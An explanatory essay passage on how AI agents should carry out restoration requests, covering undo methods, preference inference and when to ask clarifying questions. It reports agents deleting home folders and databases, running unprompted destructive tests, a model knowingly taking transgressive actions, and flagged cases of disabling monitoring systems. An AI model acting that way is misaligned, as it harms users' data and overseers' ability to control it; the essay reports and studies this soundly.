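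Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had made similar mistakes in 2025. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case from November in which the agent tried to delete a folder it had accidentally named "~". On Macs and Linux machines, "~" is also shorthand for the user's home folder, so the command deleted that instead. The following month, Willison (2025) published Claude's diagnosis of another loss, in which a command to delete three project folders had also listed the home folder.

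In these deletions, the agents seem to have been trying to remove things they were allowed to remove, but their commands pointed to the wrong folder. A better baseline would not have prevented this. This kind of mistake is easier to guard against than a misunderstanding of the goal. Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent* reports that Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it.

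A sandbox would also have helped. Vaughan found no reported deletion in which the sandbox was on, and by default it restricts Codex's edits to the current project. But the programmer's unsaved changes to prices.py are inside the project, so a sandbox would not prevent the losses in OpenAI's reversion test.

The HOME mistake doesn't explain Lemos's database either. Vaughan reports that the model had decided, unprompted, to run "destructive integration tests".

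### Newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a test in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing, project management and sales software. The testers made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to finish every task. GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. When the models also received OpenAI's default policy on when to ask for the user's approval, neither took any destructive actions.

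This is clear progress on destructive actions, but the test doesn't measure reversion. An agent could score zero without having to tell its own changes from a colleague's. The card's alignment section has no reversion score, so the April figures for GPT-5.5 are still the most direct evidence.

OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 past internal coding tasks with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. This category includes deleting data from cloud storage without asking, but also unrelated problems such as disabling monitoring systems. Destructive mistakes by recent models are therefore probably rare in ordinary use, but a single one can be expensive. In an unverified report, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user named lasertiger described losing more than $10,000 after asking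 GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, to restart a machine.

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. The company's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Checking folder names would not stop an agent that knows an action is transgressive and takes it anyway. OpenAI's reversion table covers only its own models, so it doesn't show whether models from Anthropic or Google do any better.

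### Undoing one change and keeping the next

Developers can also build undo into the software around the model, so that less depends on the model's judgement. The simplest method is to save a snapshot before the agent acts and restore it if something goes wrong. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this on 300 tasks that required undoing one change to an agent's software while keeping a later, legitimate change. Restoring the full snapshot failed on every task because it also erased the later change.

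*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compared snapshots with two more careful methods of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, including cases where somebody else had edited the file afterward. One method restored the old version only if nobody had edited the file since the agent did. The other, a three-way merge, compares the file before the agent's edit, after it, and now, and reverses the agent's changes where they don't overlap with later ones.

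| Later edit by someone else | Restore the snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's edit undone | Agent's edit undone | Agent's edit undone |
| In another paragraph | Later edit erased | No action, left to a person | Agent's edit undone, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit erased | No action, left to a person | No action, left to a person |

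Each result was the same for all four test files. The experiment is small, but the merge works for a general reason. It uses the version from just after the agent's edit, which shows which changes were the agent's. A snapshot from before the edit can't show that. But a merge compares only text, so if the programmer's new code calls a function that the agent added elsewhere in the file, the merge removes the function and breaks her code.

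Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in Git and in databases. In one test, an agent made a commit, a colleague made another, and the experimenters ran the standard command for undoing the last commit. This removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. In another test, an agent created a database table and somebody added a row to it. Deleting the table also destroyed the row, but a check against the starting state would have passed because the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A simple guard prevented both errors by refusing to undo anything once a later change had been made.

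Another approach is to log the agent's actions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that records every file it creates, changes or deletes, and can reverse the latest operation with one command. The log separates the agent's work from the user's, but it covers only changes made through the agent's own file tools. For fuller coverage, the system also takes a snapshot whenever the agent modifies files and stores it in a hidden repository, separate from the user's. The undo command reverses a logged modification by restoring a saved copy of the file, which would presumably also erase any edits the user has made to that file since.

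In visual room rearrangement, a robotics task that Luca Weihs and colleagues introduced in 2021, an agent explores a simulated room, someone moves several objects, and the agent has to put them back. One of the benchmark's scores gives credit for each object returned to its place but falls to zero if the agent disturbs an object that was already in place. This resembles OpenAI's pairing of reversion with preserved work. But the simulated room has no later changes that anyone wants to keep, such as a new book on the table, so restoring the exact past state is always correct.

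### Effects outside the snapshot

Even a careful undo can restore only what the system has recorded. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a tool that restores an agent's working folder to an earlier point. The tool can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, and it misses some things inside the folder, such as empty directories. If the folder is a Git repository, the tool restores the files but not the repository's history, so any commits the agent made remain.

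Waghmare and Sufi count a restoration as exact only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. By this standard, deleting a public message is not an exact restoration, because people may already have read it.

They rated 536 agent tools, such as functions for editing files or sending messages, by how fully someone could undo each tool's effects. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they rated 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible. These are draft ratings, prepared with help from AI. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI help, he agreed with 75 and thought the effects of 67 others were harder to undo than the draft indicated. The true share of restorable tools may therefore be smaller.

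Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured what remains of a change after it is successfully undone. They studied software that automatically rewrites customer-service agents' instructions, using simulated airline tasks. When they restored the old instructions from a saved copy, the agent's results matched its earlier ones as closely as two runs of an unchanged agent matched each other. They also had an AI system write an undo without seeing the old instructions. Its three attempts reproduced the original outcome on 75, 83 and 90 per cent of tasks, compared with 98 per cent for two runs of the unchanged agent. Having an agent reconstruct a past state from what it knows is thus less reliable than restoring a saved copy.

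The new instructions changed the outcome of 17 per cent of tasks beyond normal variation while they were in use. Across three sets of changes, 20 results went from success to failure and 18 went the other way, so the average success rate hardly moved. Someone who watched only that average would have seen little reason to investigate. In a real company, restoring the old instructions would not correct the answers customers had already received or reverse the refunds the agent had issued.

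*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and found that they focused more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests recovery separately from skill at the task, left snapshots out of its main comparison partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service. One method it tests gives identical requests the same key so that the service can recognise a repeat. This can prevent a second payment after a crash, but it doesn't refund the first one.

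A system can prepare to undo some actions in advance and delay those that can't be undone. *CoAgent* (2026) describes software for several agents that work at once and may have to undo one another's changes. Before an agent deletes a database, for example, the software saves the contents and prepares a script to restore them, because the deletion would destroy the information needed to reverse it. An email to an outsider or a payment can't be reversed by a script, so the software blocks these actions until every agent earlier in the order has finished and conflicts with their work can no longer require an undo.

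## How a system should resolve an unclear restoration request

Saved copies and delayed actions limit the damage when an agent misreads a request, but the agent still has to choose a reading. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context together don't determine what the agent should do. The same restoration request can therefore be clear in one folder and unclear in another where a colleague has saved a report since the baseline.

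### Five simple rules

The table applies five rules to two cases, the folder and the polluted lake. In the folder, a script scrambled half the files on Wednesday, before the colleague saved the report. The lake has 300 houses on its shore.

| Rule | Folder | Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Restore everything literally | Repairs the files, deletes the report | Cleans the water, demolishes the houses and the sewage works |
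| Restore only what serves the requester's purpose | Repairs the files, keeps the report | Cleans the water and keeps the houses, if clean water is the purpose |
| Undo only one's own changes | Does nothing, because the script did the damage | Demolishes the sewage works, which the agency built, and leaves the farm pollution |
| Keep later work unless told otherwise | Repairs the files, keeps the report | Keeps the houses, but also the farms that pollute the water |
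| Ask | Takes the programmer a minute | Takes months, and residents, farmers and anglers disagree |

Undoing only one's own changes is a good rule when the agent caused the problem, as when it broke login.py. It fails in the table because who made a change is a poor guide to whether anyone wants it.

To keep later work, the agent must tell it apart from damage, since the scrambling also happened after Tuesday. At the lake, farming is both legitimate later work and the source of the phosphorus, so the agency has to keep the farms and change how they use fertiliser. This is still the best default of the five because its mistakes are usually easy to fix. Anyone can later delete a report that the agent should not have kept, whereas a deleted report may be impossible to recover. The default works badly when a later addition keeps doing harm, such as a password that somebody pasted into a shared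 folder on Wednesday.

### Literal and purposive readings

The programmer can predict that a literal agent will remove everything newer than Tuesday, and a short program can check the result by comparing each file with the backup. No program can check as easily whether an agent has served the programmer's purpose. An agent that acts on purposes also has more discretion. It might decide that the programmer never wants this damage again and delete the faulty script, which another team still uses. Worry about this kind of discretion leads some judges to prefer fixed meanings.

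But people rarely list everything they want to keep. A literal agent is predictable only to someone who knows what is in the folder, and the programmer may not know about the report. The purpose of a request can also favour the literal reading. If she is trying to reproduce a fault that a customer encountered on Tuesday, she needs an exact copy, because a newer file could hide the fault.

One compromise is to let the purpose narrow the request but not widen it. The agent may spare the report because deleting it does nothing for the repair, but it has to ask before deleting the script, even if that would serve the purpose well. The agency may likewise spare the houses, but it may not close the farms based on its own theory of the goal's purpose. An agent that follows this rule will sometimes do too little, and the programmer can then ask for more.

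With software, the agent can often avoid the choice by restoring Tuesday's files into a new folder next to the current one. The programmer loses nothing under either reading, though she may have to combine the two folders herself. The agency can't do the same because it can't make a copy of the lake.

### Treating the request as evidence

An agent that acts on purposes has to infer them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In simplified notation:

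P(wish | stated goal) ∝ P(stated goal | wish, situations considered) × P(wish)

The first term on the right is high if an agent pursuing the stated goal in those situations would fulfill the wish well. Another setting controls how skilled the robot assumes the designer is.

Suppose the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that the programmer wants the report kept or doesn't care about it. If she had never seen the report, she would have typed the same instruction either way, so her words tell the agent nothing about the report and the probability stays at 50 per cent. If she had just seen it in the folder, her silence means more. Say that one in ten people who wanted the report would still have typed "the way it was on Tuesday", compared with nine in ten people who didn't care. The probability that she wants it is then

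0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10 per cent

So the agent needs to know what the programmer had seen when she wrote the instruction, as well as what she typed. At the lake, an instruction from last year is better evidence of what she wants done about the houses than one from before anyone built on the shore.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for a robot that was expected to meet only grass, dirt and its target, but the test maps were also 5 per cent lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the maps the designer considered, so the robot could infer that the stated reward gave no evidence about how to value lava. It then chose the route with the best worst-case score across the plausible rewards, which went around the lava. A robot that took the reward literally drove into the lava more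 often. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and received each square as a list of 50 numbers, although it did worse if the designer's software first sorted every square into one of the familiar types.

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem.

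Their method also brings back the problem of choosing a baseline. To calculate how bad a route would be under each plausible reward, the robot needs something to compare it with. When the researchers used the starting position, the robot tended to stay where it was whenever it was very unsure. In their tests, it did best when the baseline was the average conditions on the designer's original maps, perhaps because the new maps were so similar to those. An agency that planned this way would still have to decide whether to compare each plan with the lake of today or the lake of 1950.

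Later work keeps the premise that a stated goal is only an approximation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the agent can't observe the designer's true reward and optimises an imperfect stand-in. Language models also let researchers write the possible wishes as sentences instead of numerical weights. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues have a model propose several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. The system then uses these scores to decide whether to act or ask a clarifying question.

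### Reading wishes from the present state

People also reveal what they want by how they arrange things. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room containing a vase. The robot's reward doesn't include the vase. But a person called Alice has been walking around the room, and the vase is still intact. If she hadn't cared about it, she would probably have broken it by now by taking a shortcut.

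The robot considers every sequence of actions that Alice could have taken before it arrived, and looks for the preferences that make the present state most likely:

P(present state | preferences) = sum, over all pasts that end in this state, of P(past | preferences)

It then adds the inferred preferences to the reward it was given, with a weight that sets how much each counts.

The researchers compared this method with two methods that penalize change in five gridworlds. All three protected the vase in the first room. In another room with a moving toy train, a penalty on any difference from the starting state led the robot to break the train at once, because a broken train stays in place. In an orchard with no stated reward, the robot using this method saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples, and picked more, while robots with either penalty picked none. It also learned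 from a used battery that Alice wanted the train to keep running.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered more routes, including some that passed the vase, and avoided breaking it.

These experiments gave the robot hand-picked features and complete knowledge of how its world worked. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned models and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), an agent watches a few examples of a user's past behaviour to work out what that user means by a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple".

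Restoration is a hard case for this kind of inference because the request implies that part of the present state is wrong. The owners of the 300 houses keep repairing them, which is good evidence that people want houses there. By the same reasoning, decades of murky water might suggest that people want murky water. A robot with a good model of the lake could explain the murk as a by-product of growing crops, but it would still infer that people value crops more than clear water. That may be true of the farmers but not of the anglers, and a method with a single Alice can't represent both groups' preferences.

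The method also assumes that Alice understands the consequences of her actions, but the farmers of the 1950s didn't know what fertiliser would do to the lake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a related assumption by inferring the preferences of someone who is still learning how to act on them.

Looking at the lake of 1950 instead wouldn't solve the problem. Shah and colleagues note that people want oxygen in the air, but that a robot couldn't learn this from the atmosphere because nobody put the oxygen there. Likewise, nobody made the lake clear in 1950, so a system couldn't learn from its clarity that people wanted it clear.

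The present state is most informative about things that need upkeep, such as a mown meadow, a repaired roof or a file edited every week, and much less informative about things that persist by themselves. For features named in the request, the agent should follow the request. For everything else, signs of upkeep are a good reason to leave things alone. Where the request and those signs conflict, Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

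### What a question is worth

Asking interrupts people, so an agent needs some way to decide when it is worthwhile. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea of weighing a question's cost back to design principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, and the underlying mathematics is older still. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the rule for language-model agents:

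value of a question = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result of acting now

The agent asks if this value exceeds the cost of the question.

In the earlier example where the programmer had seen the report, the chance that she wants it is 10 per cent. If the agent erases a report she wanted, her colleague needs 100 minutes to rewrite it. If the agent keeps a report she didn't want, she needs 5 minutes to identify and delete it. Erasing the report therefore loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 minutes on average, and keeping it loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 minutes. If the agent doesn't ask, it should keep the report, even though she probably doesn't want it. A clear answer would avoid the average loss of 4.5 minutes, so the agent should ask if the question takes less of her time than that.

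| Case | Average loss if erased | Average loss if kept | Ask if the question costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that she wants the report | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% chance | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1% chance | 1 | 4.95 | 1 |
| 10% chance, and she can recover it in 2 minutes | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| The same, but she notices the loss only half the time | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An agent at 50 per cent is as unsure as it can be about the report, but asking is worth less than at 10 per cent because keeping the report is clearly the safer choice. With these losses, asking about the report is never worth more than about 4.8 minutes. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would miss this, because confidence doesn't measure how bad each mistake would be.

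The value of asking also depends on getting a usable answer. A vague question that resolves the matter only half the time is worth 2.25 minutes in the first case instead of 4.5.

If a saved copy lets her recover the report in 2 minutes, the agent should erase the report instead of keeping it, and do so without asking, since even a 15-second question would take more time than it saves. This holds only if she notices that the report is gone. If half of such losses go unnoticed until the copy has expired, the average time lost to a wrong deletion rises to 51 minutes, and keeping the report is best again. An agent that relies on a saved copy should therefore say what it removed.

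Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy along these lines. If the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, it acts and then notifies someone, but it asks first when people could only compensate for the change. It never takes an irreversible action by itself. OpenAI's published rules for its models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), are similar. The assistant should usually make an attempt and say how more information would help, but take more care when a wrong assumption could lead to something hard to reverse, such as a payment.

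At the lake, the agency should ask whether people would accept whitefish from another lake in place of the extinct ones, because opinions may well differ and the agency may never be able to remove the new fish once they breed. It hardly needs to ask whether 300 families want to keep their homes, since it can predict the answer.

### Many small questions

Suppose that people have added 200 small files to the folder since Tuesday. The chance that someone wants any given file is again 10 per cent, but a wrong deletion wastes only 2 minutes and a needless file 0.1 minutes. Keeping one file wastes 0.09 minutes on average, far less than the minute it takes to ask about it. Keeping all 200 wastes 18 minutes on average, while asking about each would take 200 minutes. A single 3-minute question about all of them would save 15 minutes, but only if the files have enough in common for one answer to cover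 them, for example because the same program created them.

An answer can also cover future requests. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* lets users make a permission persistent, so that it doesn't ask again about the same kind of command. This saves time, but a permission to delete temporary files may still apply after the project it was meant for has ended.

Without such shortcuts, an agent would interrupt people often. Waghmare and Sufi applied their cautious rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs and counted 1,904 points where the agent would have stopped for approval. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a stop. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its permission requests, and that Anthropic introduced a more automatic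 mode partly because people tire of the requests. A person who has approved the last fifty requests may not read the next one carefully, even if it would delete the report.

When several agents put questions to the same person, whether a question is worth asking also depends on which other agents are waiting. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that can search for an answer themselves, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with other work can be better off asking early, because it loses no time while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

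Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the answer is on record, and each search finds a recorded answer half the time. The first search then has a 25 per cent chance of success, the second has 17 per cent if the first fails, and the third has 10 per cent if both fail. For the folder, the agent could check the report's edit history before asking anyone.

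Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks questions by considering each task separately is optimal. On 864 simulated sets of tasks, their method of coordinating the agents cut total costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three standard rules. They assume that the person always answers correctly, which favours asking.

### How well models notice and ask

The calculation helps only if the agent notices that a request is unclear. Ji and colleagues tested this on 69 kinds of software operations, including reverting a bad commit, resetting a branch and rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each task, which differed in how clearly the request stated the action and its target, and in how far a mistake would spread. The agents could act without approval.

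Across five combinations of model and agent software, agents affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted. The vagueness of the target mattered most. Among runs with an action, 68 per cent were fully correct when the request named its target precisely, compared with only 9 per cent when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates.

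The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. But they acted almost equally often whether a mistake would stay contained (65.5 per cent) or spread to shared systems (64.0 per cent), so they were evidently not weighing how much harm a mistake could do. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target, unlike a dangerous command, gives an agent something concrete to ask about.

The model and its surrounding software both affected how often agents asked. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 per cent of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38 to 45 per cent. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32 per cent of runs inside OpenAI's Codex program but in 10.5 per cent inside OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask. Two of the three models were small, and the results combine all 69 kinds of task, with no separate figure for restoration.

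Newer models also rarely ask for clarification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four agent programs on 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in total. They made the goal, background information or constraints ambiguous or missing. Averaged over these conditions, agents asked for clarification in 26.6 per cent of runs in one program and 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three.

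The results for constraints matter most for restoration, because people often forget to state constraints such as "keep my colleague's report". With full instructions, agents finished the task and obeyed every constraint in 76.5 per cent of runs. When the constraints were ambiguous, this fell to 33.7 per cent. When the constraints were missing, agents still finished as many tasks as before, but they broke at least one constraint in every run they finished. That result is partly unfair to the agents, since a person might also break a rule that nobody mentioned. The result for ambiguous constraints is more worrying, because the agents had some warning.

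Huang and colleagues substituted results from runs with full instructions to estimate the effect of answering the agents' questions, which nobody did in this test. They estimated that answers would have raised success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but by only about 3 when the constraints were unclear. The agents' main failing with constraints was that they seldom asked about them.

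When models do ask, they often ask poor questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models they had only prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) likewise describes a tendency towards safe, generic questions. For the folder, the agent could ask, "Your colleague saved a report here on Wednesday, after the script ran. Should I keep it?" The programmer can answer that in a few seconds, whereas "Could you clarify what you mean by restore?" leaves her to guess what the agent is unsure about.

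More reasoning doesn't reliably help a system resolve an unclear request. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when they could reason for longer, apparently because they spent the extra effort improving an answer based on their first interpretation.

Calculating the value of each question works better. In simulated household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' unstated preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, it was the only method that asked for less clarification overall when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. A similar calculation tested by Dong and colleagues matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings across guessing games, medical diagnosis,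 flight booking and shopping.

Both teams fixed the value of success and the penalty for asking a question in advance. An agent working in a real folder would have to estimate how much the report matters to a colleague it has never dealt with.

### What a clear request includes

The person who makes the request can often prevent the problem more cheaply than the agent can solve it. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use, because agents so rarely ask about constraints. A restoration request should also answer some questions that other requests don't raise:

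| Question | Folder | Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Why go back? | A script scrambled some files | Algae have ruined the fishing and swimming |
| To which date, and by which record? | Tuesday at 6 pm, from the nightly backup | 1945–1955, from surveys and sediment cores |
| To what was, or to what would have been? | What the folder would be without the script | The lake without the pollution, in today's climate |
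| Which features must match, and how closely? | Contents of the damaged files, exactly | Phosphorus and native species, within a range |
| What has to stay? | Everything that people have added or edited since | Homes, the sewage works, public records |
| What may the agent do? | Edit damaged files, delete nothing | Work with farmers, within a budget |
| What if part of it is impossible? | List the files it couldn't repair | Report the gap, and let the public choose a substitute |
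| Who answers questions, and when must the agent ask? | The programmer, if someone has edited a damaged file since | An elected board, before anything irreversible |
| How will someone check? | Compare the damaged files with the backup and the rest with a copy from before the repair | Independent surveys of the water, the wildlife and the shore |

Restoring the lake requires a long document and probably a public hearing. For the folder, the programmer can cover nearly all of this in a short message: "A script scrambled some files here on Wednesday. Restore those files from Tuesday night's backup and leave everything else alone. If anyone has edited one of them since, ask me first. Save a copy of the folder before you start, and list what you changed."
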